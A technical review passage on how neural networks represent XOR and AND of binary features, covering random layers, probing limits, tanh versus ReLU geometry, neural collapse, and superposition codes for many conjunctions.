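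In a small test, a commenter passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU networks with skip connections, which add a network's input to its output. XORs of the input bits were readable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when each bit appeared once. Copying leaves fewer distinct bits to share the same units, so each pair of bits gets a stronger signal. Transformers often hold features redundantly too, but the commenter wasn't sure they do so enough for this effect.

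If the XOR were as strong as the features themselves, a probe fitted to predict *a* on data where *b* is always false should fail when *b* is always true. In the first case, *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so the probe relies on both. In the second, they are opposites, so their contributions cancel and accuracy drops to chance. Probes usually don't fail this way. For example, a truth probe fitted on the "Alice" statements worked on the "Bob" statements.

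A weaker XOR would resolve this. If its direction is r times as long as the direction for a, the probe's gap between true and false shrinks from 1 + r² to 1 − r², which is still positive when r is below 1. With the random layer's r of 0.60, the gap falls from 1.36 to 0.64 and the probe still works. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components of the activations, while their XOR began to show only from about the sixth.

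### Every pairwise AND from random weights

In the same year, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved a general result about untrained layers. Their inputs are features coded 0 or 1, of which only a small, fixed number can be 1 at once. The layer consists of N ReLU units with random weights and no added constants. They show that, except with negligible probability, a weighted sum of the units can recover the AND of any two features. Its value is within ε of 1 when both features are active and within ε of 0 otherwise, where

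ε ≈ 1/√N, or equivalently N ≈ 1/ε²

if we leave out logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many units, while the number of features affects the width only through those factors.

The readout for a pair of features uses only the signs of their weights. It adds the outputs of the units where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. The table gives the average output in each group when no other feature is active and the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

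| Active features | Signs agree | Signs differ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only one feature is active, the weight from the other has no effect, so neurons whose two weights have the same sign and neurons whose weights have opposite signs have the same average activation. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is higher in the same-sign group.

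A single unit predicts the AND very poorly because its output depends mostly on the size of its weights. Averaging over many units reduces this variation. If we rescale the readout so that it averages 1 when both features are active, its typical error with one feature active is about 3/√N, where N is the number of units. That is 0.3 with 100 units and 0.03 with 10,000. Any other active features add their weights to every unit's sum and increase the error, so the theorem limits how many can be active at once. The probability of a large error falls so steeply with width that a modest number of extra units is enough to cover all the many pairs of features.

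XOR requires little beyond AND. In this coding, a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b), and the layer's units also allow a readout of each single feature, based on the signs of that feature's weights. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain the XORs in language models. The shuffled LLaMA is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, although the theorem assumes clean, sparse inputs, which the probed layer of a shuffled Transformer may not receive.

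Members of the same team had earlier tested the idea at a small scale, with 100 inputs and 100 units. They trained networks to output all pairwise ANDs, or all pairwise XORs, then gave the first layer new random weights, froze it, and trained only the readouts. The errors were about as small as before. The team considered this weak evidence because they had no standard for how small an error counted as success. For AND, the formula (a + b)/2 − 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4 and needs no hidden units. Nearly all the errors with the random layer were smaller than 1/4. For XOR, no weighted sum of the raw inputs can guarantee an error below 1/2.

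The theorem concerns readouts chosen with knowledge of the weights. Shi and colleagues point out that such results give no guarantee for a probe fitted to a limited number of examples, and that the logarithmic factors can be enormous. For a related construction with designed weights, they give a factor of about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

### From readable to used

Even the three-unit layer shows what Shi and colleagues call the gap between existence and use. Suppose its output is h₃ − 0.15, which is positive exactly when a is true. A probe on the layer recovers XOR with 100% accuracy. If we set h₂ to zero, no linear readout can recover XOR, but the network's four answers don't change.

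So the probe's success isn't evidence that training created the XOR or that the output depends on it. Hänni and colleagues also warn that even when directions explain a large share of the variance in the activations, such as 80%, this may be poor evidence that the network uses them. It is especially easy to misinterpret a probe's success in trained networks that compute many ANDs in few units, because an AND probe might have succeeded before training.

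An experimenter can test a feature's margin by adding random noise to the hidden activations and measuring how quickly the probe's accuracy falls. Features with a narrow margin fail first, and a narrow margin also limits what later layers can do. Hänni and colleagues give an example with two numbers between −1 and 1, where the features are "the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive". Each feature is perfectly separable, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and no single further layer can make the AND of the two separable. If a readout stays within a small error of 0 or 1 for each feature, two units are enough to make their AND readable. A wide margin doesn't prove that training created it, because a random layer that receives only two bits already gives XOR a fairly wide margin. The network may still use a feature with a narrow margin, since large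 output weights can amplify a weak signal.

*Comparison with the untrained network.* This baseline was informative for LLaMA-2-13B. For two clean bits, comparing only accuracy is nearly useless because the untrained score is usually 100% already. Comparing margins is more informative. A rise above the baseline still does not show why it happened, since training could make an XOR easier to read as a side effect of learning something else. The baseline also helps to predict which of several competing features a network will learn.

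*Altering units.* Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature from weakest, that it is present in the activations, to strongest, that it explains the network's computation. Probes support only the weaker claims, and the stronger ones require interventions. In a layer like the random one above, every unit contributes to the readout of every AND, so removing one unit disturbs all the readouts slightly and reveals little about any of them. The experimenter has to shift the whole layer along the direction for one AND. Because that direction overlaps with those of other features, a change in the output may come from one of them instead.

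An experimenter cannot change a XOR b alone by swapping in activations from another input, because any input with a different XOR also differs in a or b. Shifting the layer's activations along the XOR direction does change the XOR alone, but it can produce activations that no real input would cause, and the network may process those differently from normal ones.

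## Four input clusters: when the hidden layer keeps only the label

Even a random hidden layer can make every grouping of two-bit inputs decodable, so training can either strengthen or weaken features that the label doesn't require. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, found that the outcome depends heavily on the hidden units' activation function. During training, these features became harder to decode from tanh networks and easier to decode from ReLU networks.

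### The task

The researchers drew four random points as cluster centres and made the inputs by adding random noise to them. Two clusters, p and q, have the label 1, and the other two, r and s, have the label 0. The network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights leading into it. Each output weight stays fixed at +1 or −1, which simplifies the analysis. The results were much the same when the output weights were also trained. Each result comes from 20 networks.

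We can divide four clusters into two pairs in three ways, and the label is one of them. We can describe all three by giving each cluster two bits, a and b. Cluster p is "a and not b", q is "b and not a", r is "a and b", and s is "neither". The label is then a XOR b, and the two groupings the network isn't trained on are a and b.

A parameter δ controls how easily a weighted sum of the raw inputs can predict the label. One set of centres with the right properties is

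(a, b, δ × label)

with every value coded as +1 or −1. At δ = 0 the third coordinate vanishes and the centres form a square with p and q at opposite corners, which is ordinary XOR. At δ = 1 all four centres are equally far apart, and a flat boundary can produce any of the three groupings. The randomly drawn centres correspond to δ = 1.

### Measuring how the clusters are arranged

The same feature can be linearly decodable from very different arrangements of the clusters. Alleman and his co-authors therefore also measured the arrangement itself.

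*Alignment* compares two tables of similarities. For the hidden layer, we subtract the average activation and then take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. The same steps applied to the labels or to the raw inputs give a second table. The alignment of tables K₁ and K₂ is

C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) × Tr(K₂K₂))

where Tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals 1 when the tables have the same pattern. *Target alignment* compares the hidden layer with the labels, and *input alignment* compares it with the raw inputs.

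The *parallelism score* measures whether a feature keeps the same direction in the hidden layer when other features change. For the label, we draw one arrow from r to p, where a is true, and another from s to q, where a is false. The score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

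*Cross-condition generalisation* is a classifier's accuracy on conditions that were not in the data used to fit it. Here, one would fit a classifier to predict the label using p and r, then test it on q and s. The truth probe that was fitted on "Alice" statements and worked on "Bob" statements passed this kind of test.

The table gives the values for three idealised arrangements without noise.

| Arrangement of the clusters | Target alignment | Parallelism of the label | Cross-condition accuracy | Can a probe read a? |
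|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, one per label | 1 | 1 | 100% | no |
| Four equidistant points | 0.58 | 0 | 50% | yes |
| A square with equal labels at opposite corners | 0 | −1 | 0% | yes |

Accuracy falls to zero in the last row because the direction that separates p from r puts q and s in the wrong classes. The four conjunction units of a ReLU network for XOR produce the middle row because each input activates a different unit.

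If the direction for a XOR b is r times as long as the direction for a, and the two are at right angles, the parallelism score of a is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). This is the ratio of the two probe gaps calculated for the language-model experiments. A wide random ReLU layer that receives only two bits has r = 0.60, which gives a score of 0.47.

### What training changed

With equidistant clusters, both tanh and ReLU networks learned to separate the classes, and the label became easier to decode during training. The tanh networks ended with high target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition generalisation. The ReLU networks had higher input alignment, so they preserved more of the clusters' original arrangement.

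Decoding accuracy for the untrained groupings was high in both kinds of network, but it fell during training in the tanh networks and rose in the ReLU networks. The tanh layers therefore moved towards a label-only arrangement but did not completely erase the other groupings. In Hermann and Lampinen's terms, tanh training suppressed these features and ReLU training enhanced them, although no easier predictor was competing with the label.

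### One unit through training

To explain the difference, Alleman and colleagues examined how a unit's input weights w change. Leaving out the learning rate, the update is

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ. The factor εᵢ is the unit's output weight times the error, which is the label minus the network's output. For a unit with a positive output weight, it is positive on p and q and negative on r and s. The factor f′ is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at its current sum, and it determines how much each input counts.

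For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so inputs that leave the unit inactive have no influence on its weights. For tanh, the slope is close to 1 when the sum is near zero and falls towards 0 when the sum is far from zero, so the inputs with the most influence are the ones the unit doesn't yet respond to strongly.

In this example, one unit has an output weight of +1, and the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Training on an input then changes the unit's sum only for that input's cluster. If the learning rate times the size of the error is 0.1 at every step, the numbers change as follows.

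| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at the start | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| ReLU: sum after one step | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| tanh: sum after one step | 0.86 | −0.31 | 0.21 | −0.67 |
| ReLU: activation after 50 steps | 5.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh: activation after 50 steps | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.94 | −0.95 |

After one step, the difference between the sums for p and q has grown from 1.20 to 1.30 in the ReLU unit and shrunk to 1.17 in the tanh unit. After 50 steps, the ReLU unit responds only to p. The tanh unit has almost the same activation on p as on q, and a little noise would hide the remaining difference. In real training, the errors shrink as the network improves, which slows the growth but doesn't change its direction.

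If a ReLU unit instead started with positive sums on both p and q, both sums would grow by the same amount at each step, and the unit would end up responding mainly to the label. With random starting weights and centres at right angles, a quarter of the positive units start this way, half start active on only one cluster, and a quarter start active on neither. This agrees with the trained ReLU networks, where some units became tuned to the label and others to differences within a class. In the tanh networks, all the units turned towards the label.

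Tanh differs from ReLU in two ways that could matter here. It levels off at both ends, and it is nearly a straight line around zero, where training starts. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained networks of units that cut ReLU off at 1:

f(z) = min(max(z, 0), 1)

This function levels off at both ends but has a kink at zero, and networks using it behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU sideways, so that its straight part included zero, raised target alignment only modestly. Levelling off at both ends is therefore the main cause.

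### From equidistant clusters to XOR

As δ falls from 1 towards 0, the label becomes harder to extract from the raw inputs. The tanh networks still discarded most of the input arrangement at every δ above a small threshold. The ReLU networks changed gradually, with more units tuned to differences within a class as δ fell.

At δ = 0, neither kind of network produced a label-like hidden layer. Target alignment, parallelism and cross-condition generalisation were all low. The average of p and q equals the average of r and s, so there is no direction from one class average to the other, and every unit became tuned to differences within a class.

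No choice of weights could have avoided this. Opposite corners of a square have the same total, so any unit's sums satisfy

sum on p + sum on q = sum on r + sum on s

Suppose a unit had one activation on both p and q and a lower one on both r and s. Since tanh and ReLU never decrease as their input rises, both sums on the left would exceed both sums on the right, so the totals could not be equal. The same argument rules out a higher activation on r and s. One layer of such units therefore can't give all inputs in each class the same activations while keeping the two classes distinct.

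The hidden layer can merge one pair of inputs that share a label without merging the other. The sigmoid networks trained on XOR gave (1, 0) and (0, 1) nearly the same activations but kept (0, 0) and (1, 1) apart.

### Noise, several labels and more layers

The researchers also varied the noise in the training inputs while keeping the noise in the measurements constant. As the training noise rose, the hidden layers of tanh networks switched abruptly from resembling the labels to preserving the arrangement of the inputs. With a larger δ, the switch happened at a higher noise level. A tanh unit can become tuned to the label only if the separation between the classes is large enough compared with the noise.

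ReLU networks responded much less, but moderate noise made their layers somewhat more label-like. Units that would otherwise have stayed tuned to one cluster could drift towards the label. Very high noise reversed the effect. Alleman and colleagues suspect that the weights then pick up other directions in the input, but leave this for later work.

In another experiment, the network had two outputs and the four clusters had the label pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The only grouping the network was not trained on was the XOR of the two labels. A unit with a weight of +1 to both outputs receives a positive push on the (1, 1) cluster and a negative one on (0, 0). On the other two clusters, the errors from the two outputs cancel.

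A tanh unit responds to both pushes, so its activation ends up positive on (1, 1), negative on (0, 0) and near zero on the other two clusters, which is roughly the sum of the two labels. In a ReLU unit, the negative push stops once the unit outputs zero on (0, 0), so the unit mainly detects when both labels are 1. About half the ReLU units, those connected to both outputs, became selective for a single cluster in this way. This selectivity depends partly on the output weights, whereas with one label it depended only on the starting input weights.

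The contrast also held in tasks with 8 or 32 clusters, where the number of labels ranged from one to one fewer than the number of clusters. Target alignment always rose more steeply for tanh as the arrangement of the inputs became more similar to that of the labels. The effect had the same direction in image classifiers, including the 18-layer ResNet-18, but its size varied.

The proof that XOR can't produce a label-only layer applies to a single hidden layer. With two, the first can turn the square into four equidistant points, and the second can then merge the clusters in each class. Networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, trained on tasks with 32 clusters and 5 labels, showed a gradual version of this, with target alignment rising and input alignment falling from layer to layer. In the harder task, the labels depended on a nonlinear combination of five underlying bits, such as their parity.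 The final layers of tanh networks were again more label-like than those of ReLU networks, especially on the harder task.

### Neural collapse

A hidden layer that keeps only the label is the small-scale version of *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They found that the ratio of within-class to between-class variation in the last-layer activations fell during training. Neural collapse happens late in training, starting when the training error reaches zero, according to Kothapalli's *Neural Collapse* (2022).

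*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the properties that define full collapse. All activations for a class move to the class average. The averages end up at equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them. The output weights for each class line up with its average, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average. With two classes, the averages are two points on opposite sides of the centre.

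Earlier theories explained the collapse by treating the last-layer activations as numbers that training could set freely. Alleman and his co-authors object that training can only change the weights, so the inputs and the nonlinear function limit which activations are possible. For example, the equation for the square rules out collapse for XOR with one hidden layer.

Collapse is possible with equidistant clusters. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) study ReLU networks whose loss is the squared error plus the squared sizes of the weights in both layers. They prove that, for equidistant clusters without noise, every set of weights with the lowest possible loss produces collapse, giving all inputs of a class the same activations. This seems to contradict the ReLU result above.

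The penalty explains the difference. Suppose the network has to output 1 on both p and q, the centres have length 1 and lie at right angles, and the penalty is equally strong in both layers. A unit with activation A on one cluster needs an output weight of 1/A, so it adds A² + 1/A², or at least 2, to the penalty. Two such units add at least 4. A single unit with activation A on both clusters adds 2A² + 1/A², which can be as low as 2.83 because the clusters share an output weight.

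Alleman's main experiments fix the output weights at ±1, which removes this saving, and their update rule contains no penalty. Their ReLU networks therefore kept the clusters apart because of where the units started and how they grew, even though a label-only layer was also possible. In Wang's simulations, which included the penalty, gradient descent reached the predicted arrangement.

Similarity tables don't show how many units carry the label. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) analysed very wide networks that fit their training data. A large share of the layer carried each class with sigmoid units, but only a few units did with ReLU, although the similarity tables looked much alike. Removing units one at a time could therefore give very different results in two layers with the same target alignment and parallelism.

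### Training on many labels

A hidden layer that keeps only an example's class can represent only one variable, as a conference abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) points out. The abstract reports brain recordings from monkeys in which several variables were present at once and each still generalised to new conditions.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, showed how training on several labels can produce such an arrangement. A separate network first scrambled five continuous variables into 500 input values. For each label, they drew a random flat boundary through the space of the five variables and set the label by which side an input fell on. A multilayer network then learned all the labels at once.

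The last hidden layer collapsed to a single dimension with one label and was dominated by a two-dimensional arrangement with two. Once there were more labels than variables, classifiers fitted on half of the input space worked well on the other half, and their accuracy passed 90% with eight labels. With nine labels, a linear readout fitted on one half explained more than 80% of the variance of the variables on the other half, although the labels never gave the variables' exact values.

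The researchers explain this by counting dimensions. Training pushes the last hidden layer towards a weighted combination of the labels, and P labels of this kind based on D variables vary along only about min(P, D) directions. Ten labels based on five variables therefore need about five directions, and the network can produce all ten labels by representing the variables themselves.

The argument fails for labels with no such common structure. In a control experiment, Johnston and Fusi cut the space into compartments and assigned each one to a class at random. Such labels are nearly uncorrelated, so each adds its own direction, and the variables didn't get clean directions. With 15 flat-boundary labels alongside more than 45 random ones, the directions for the variables stayed mostly intact. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) found a similar effect of multiple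 labels in recurrent networks, which process inputs over time. Linear readouts fitted on three quadrants of the input space explained 96% of the variance in the fourth.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer when the labels are the underlying bits. At the lowest penalised loss, every bit has a parallelism score of 1, both in sufficiently wide ReLU networks and in tanh networks in the limit of many units. Despite this shared score, each active ReLU unit responds to one value of one bit, while tanh units generally mix several bits. This optimum has none of the conjunction detectors found in Alleman's two-label ReLU networks.

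### Exact solutions for parallelism during training

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate the parallelism score throughout training instead of only at the end. Their main model is a linear network, which has no nonlinear function in its hidden layer. The data contain two binary features, such as shape and colour. For shape, let ν be the squared strength of the shape–colour XOR divided by the squared strength of shape itself. The parallelism score is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), which is the earlier formula with ν = r². At the end of training it reaches

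(1 − √(ν_in × ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_in × ν_target))

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_target the outputs that the network has to learn. If either contains shape but none of the XOR, the final score is 1. With equidistant inputs (ν_in = 1) and ν_target = 0.25, the score is 0.33. With five hidden layers instead of one, the corresponding formula gives 0.52, closer to the targets' own score of 0.6.

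When the starting weights are small and ν_in × ν_target is below 1, the parallelism score can climb close to 1, stay there for a long time and then fall to its final value. A researcher who measures it while it is high could mistake a temporary arrangement for a permanent one. In small image networks, smaller starting weights also led to a higher peak, as the theory predicts.

The theory offers an explanation of the tanh–ReLU difference in very wide nonlinear networks. Networks whose units apply the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, behave much like the linear model. In ReLU networks, parallelism depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even when the targets contain no XOR, the units' sums become perfectly parallel only if ν_in is at most 1. This ReLU formula applies only when shape and colour are equally strong in the targets. They aren't in Alleman's single-label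 task, so the formula doesn't directly predict its results.

Yang, Saxe and Latham also prove that applying either nonlinear function can't raise a positive score and usually lowers it. For a ReLU layer whose sums represent two bits equally strongly and contain no XOR, the calculated score falls from 1 for the sums to 0.47 for the activations, the same value as in the random layer. In Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B, replacing the nonlinear function with a linear one in the block just before the measured activations raised the score for all 18 concepts tested, each a translation pair such as English–Spanish.

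The proof by Wang and colleagues, in which ReLU activations reach a score of 1, rests on different assumptions. Yang, Saxe and Latham assume that the output weights are always the best possible ones for the current hidden layer, and that the units' sums follow a bell curve throughout training. At Wang's optimum the sums don't follow a bell curve, because the units form separate groups, each tuned to one value of one label. Alleman's ReLU units also split into groups, though many respond to single clusters, and a bell curve doesn't describe them either. The infinite-width solution therefore can't show which groups of specialised units a ReLU network will form.

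## AND labels: many conjunctions in few units

Without direct connections from input to output, a network needs at least two hidden units for XOR but only one for AND. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, that unit is

h = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The layer does not need a separate unit for a or b. Because h is both the conjunction and the label, only a compound rule can separate the conjunction from the label.

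Some labels are true when both members of at least one of several pairs are true. A network can learn such a label by using a separate unit for each pair, or by spreading each pair over several units that it also uses for other pairs.

### Three pairs in shared units

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) call this sharing *feature channel coding*. They introduce it with a hand-built layer that computes three ANDs: x₃ with x₆, x₂ with x₄, and x₇ with x₉. Each pair has a *code*, a set of hidden units that receive a weight of 1 from both inputs. Every unit adds a constant of −1.

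The code for x₃ and x₆ consists of units 4 and 10. If x₃ and x₆ are the only true inputs, both units output ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and all the others output 0. If only x₃ is true, units 4 and 10 output ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Each unit in the code therefore computes the whole AND, and a later layer can average their outputs.

The codes for the other two pairs overlap in unit 2. Suppose x₂ and x₄ use units 2 and 5, x₇ and x₉ use units 2 and 8, and the readout for each pair averages its two units.

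| True inputs | Unit 2 | Unit 5 | Unit 8 | Readout for x₂ AND x₄ | Readout for x₇ AND x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₇ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂, x₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂, x₄, x₇ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The wrong values in the last two columns are *interference*, which occurs when the readout for one feature includes another feature's activity through a shared unit. One true input causes no interference. With two true inputs, the readouts for false ANDs reach 0.5, and a threshold of 0.75 removes them. With three, the readout for x₇ AND x₉ is 1 even though x₉ is false, the same value it has when both are true.

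Sharing therefore works only if the inputs are *sparse*, meaning few are true at once. Longer codes also help. If each pair used five units, with one still in common, the false readout in the last row would fall from 1 to 0.4.

Researchers call it *superposition* when a layer represents or computes more features than it has units. Features must then share units, but they can also share them when there are plenty, as in this example.

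### Eight pairs after training

To find out whether gradient descent produces such codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output. They divided the inputs into eight separate pairs, and the label was true if both inputs in at least one pair were true. The training set contained 30,000 random examples, half of them labeled true, with two to six true inputs in each. They trained the network for 2,000 passes through this set.

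In the units with positive output weights, the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights into units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These units also had negative constants, so one true input had much less effect than two. Across ten networks trained on such formulas, the constants of the positive units averaged −0.61. In networks trained on a plain OR of the inputs, which needs no threshold, they averaged 0.008.

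Unit 4 responded to four different pairs, so you can't tell from its activation alone which pair is true. The inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different pairs, and their codes overlap only in units 0 and 4. When both are true, the positive signal is much weaker than when x₃ and x₁₁ are true, because x₃ and x₁₁ share six units.

Units with negative output weights counteract the remaining false signal. In most of these units, the two inputs of a pair have weights of opposite sign, so they largely cancel when both are true, but one of them alone can activate the unit. Such a unit detects "a and not b" and lowers the output in response. Unit 3, for example, has positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, so it lowers the output when both are true. Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it is much less active when those two are true.

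Eight units, one per pair, would have been enough for this formula, but training produced units shared between pairs. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is more likely to reach overlapping codes because many more solutions use them than use one unit per pair, though they haven't tested this. Either way, a unit that responds to several features isn't evidence that the network has run out of units.

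### Recovering the formula from the weights

For formulas of this type, the first weight matrix is enough to identify which inputs are paired. Each column contains the weights from one input to all the hidden units. Adler and colleagues took the absolute value of every weight, then paired each input with the one whose column correlated most strongly with its own. With absolute values, paired columns still match in the negative units, where their signs differ.

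They tested the procedure on ten random formulas for each combination of layer size and training-set size. It almost always recovered the entire formula once the training set was large enough for the network to reach a low error on new inputs. Random guessing in a 16-input network would find the right partner for only one input in 15.

The procedure assumes that the formula consists of pairs that share no inputs. It also requires knowing how the inputs enter the network. When a fixed matrix mixed the inputs first, the trained weights looked random, and the codes became visible only after the researchers multiplied the weights by that matrix.

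A pattern in the weights doesn't show how well the activations identify a particular conjunction. Adler and colleagues tested this using a network with 128 hidden units and a label that is true when a string of 128 bits contains four consecutive 1s. For each starting position, they defined the code as the units with a positive output weight and positive weights from all four bits. In the network they measured, a code contained about 13 units on average, and a pair of codes shared about two units.

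They then used only these codes and the units' activations to decide where the runs of 1s were. Across 50 trained networks, this gave exactly the right set of starting positions on 83% of test inputs, although the training labels did not include the positions of the runs. The layer therefore contained information about individual conjunctions as well as the label. The codes were less accurate than the full network at predicting the label, missing 7.7% of true cases compared with 1.7%. The decoder ignored all units with negative output weights, which may explain part of the difference.

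Training can also produce conjunctions that aren't in the experimenter's formula. In another experiment, the label was an AND of eight ORs, starting with "(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂)". Adler and colleagues expected the hidden units to compute the ORs, but most units had negative output weights and detected pairs in which both inputs were false. This is equivalent to the original rule, since the label is false exactly when both inputs in some pair are false.

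### How codes form and when they no longer fit

Adler and colleagues used ANDs of four inputs to follow the codes during training and find their limits. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, and the number of ANDs ranged from 2 to 64. In each true example, all four inputs of some AND were true. The false examples had exactly three of the four true, which made the task harder because the network couldn't rely on a rough count of the true inputs.

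With 32 units and four ANDs, the weights started with random signs, so a unit's weights for an AND's four inputs were most often two positive and two negative. In units with positive output weights, the all-positive pattern became much more common during the first pass through the data and stopped increasing after the second, when the reported training error was still about 55%.

The error disappeared only later, as many of the negative units switched to a pattern with three negative weights and one positive. Adler and colleagues give the example

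ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄ + 1)

This unit outputs 0 when all four inputs are true and 1 when x₁, x₂ or x₃ is the only false input, so a negative output weight lowers the network's output for those incomplete ANDs. The unit also outputs 0 when only x₄ is false, so other units have to lower the network's output in that case.

In all three layer sizes, errors started to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden units. The researchers explain this by counting how many codes fit. About half the units had positive output weights, and about half the weights into those units were positive. If there are j units, ℓ inputs and k ANDs, and each all-positive pattern uses up four weights, then

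patterns per AND ≈ (j/2 × ℓ/2) / 4k = jℓ / 16k

With 32 of each, this gives 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly 2. Errors began when the average fell below a value between 1.5 and 2. Networks with several outputs had a similar limit. With 32 hidden units and eight ANDs per output, a network got both outputs right on 97% of test inputs. With four outputs (32 ANDs in total), error rates tended to be around a third.

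The limit of one AND per unit may be specific to this design. The formula gives two patterns per AND exactly when k = j with 32 inputs, and would do so at k = 2j with 64, but these experiments kept the number of inputs fixed. The formula is also only a rule of thumb, because a positive weight can contribute to several ANDs that share an input. Completely random signs would give j/32 all-positive patterns per AND regardless of the number of ANDs, but the formula gives fewer than that beyond 64 ANDs.

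All-positive patterns were more common in the trained networks than in matrices with random signs, which supports the view that training created them. The evidence that running out of codes causes the errors is weaker, because it shows only that the two happen at about the same point.

### Every pair from a narrow layer

*Universal AND* is Hänni and colleagues' name for the task of making the AND of every pair of sparse inputs readable. A wide enough random layer does this without training. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied what training adds.

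The main network had 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden ReLU units and one output for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Exactly three inputs were true in each example, so nearly all the target outputs were 0. Newgas therefore weighted the loss to give equal importance to pairs with zero, one and two true inputs, and also penalised large weights.

In the trained network, each unit's weights took only two values, one positive and one negative. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in how they were assigned. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the units therefore fall into four groups according to their weights on those inputs. The table gives each group's activations when no other input is true and the constant is 0.05.

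| Weights from v₁ and v₂ | Share of units | Neither true | Only v₁ | Only v₂ | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both positive | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁: v₁ positive, v₂ negative | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂: v₁ negative, v₂ positive | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: both negative | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A − B₁ − B₂ + C) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row combines the average activations of the four groups and equals v₁ AND v₂. For every pair, each unit belongs to one of the four groups, so every unit contributes to every output. Newgas calls such a circuit *dense*. With different readout weights, the same units also yield XOR or any other function of the two inputs. XOR needs larger weights than v₁ alone, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights should tend to find v₁ instead.

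#### The effect of other true inputs

When a third input is true, it raises a unit's sum by 0.1 or lowers it by 0.25, depending on its weight into that unit. If v₁ and v₂ are both false, this affects the four groups equally on average, but with a limited number of units their averages differ slightly by chance. For 1,000 units with the values above, the typical error in the readout is

- 0 if no other input is true
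- 0.04 if one other input is true
- 0.12 if three are true

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units. With 100 units and three other true inputs, it would be 0.37, which makes the readout for some pairs hard to distinguish from the correct value of 1.

Networks no longer learned this circuit when the inputs were not sparse enough. With ten or more true inputs out of 100, some networks approximated the AND as 0.4(v₁ + v₂), and others left the first layer at its starting weights and trained only the readout. This happened especially when the network had no more hidden units than inputs.

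At the other extreme, Newgas gave the network enough units to use one for every pair, which would have removed the interference. Training still produced the dense circuit, probably because the penalty favours many small weights over a few large ones. An earlier post about the same experiments, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, reports that the weights fell less neatly into two values when the number of true inputs varied between examples.

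Learning the first layer brought only a modest gain. A baseline with random, untrained first-layer weights and a trained readout had a similar pattern of readout weights, and its loss was worse only by a constant factor.

#### Why Newgas could fit more ANDs

Newgas's network computed almost five times as many ANDs as it had units, while the networks of Adler and colleagues began to fail at one AND per unit. The difference is probably largely due to the readouts. Newgas's network had a separate set of output weights for each pair, which could cancel the interference affecting that pair. With a single output, each unit has only one output weight, so it has the same effect on the label whichever pair activated it. Adler and colleagues also used longer ANDs and made a larger fraction of the inputs true in each example. They report that networks trained on shorter ANDs can handle many more of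 them.

### The sparse construction and the lower bounds

For their first proof about Universal AND, Hänni and colleagues designed a layer by hand. It connects each input to each unit with probability

p = log²m / √d

where m is the number of inputs and d the number of units. A connection has a weight of 1, all other weights are 0, and every unit adds a constant of −1. To read the AND of two inputs, one averages the units connected to both. This resembles the codes in the three-pair example, but here the code for a pair is the overlap between two inputs' connections. Two inputs can't have identical connections in this task, because each input also has to form an AND with every other input.

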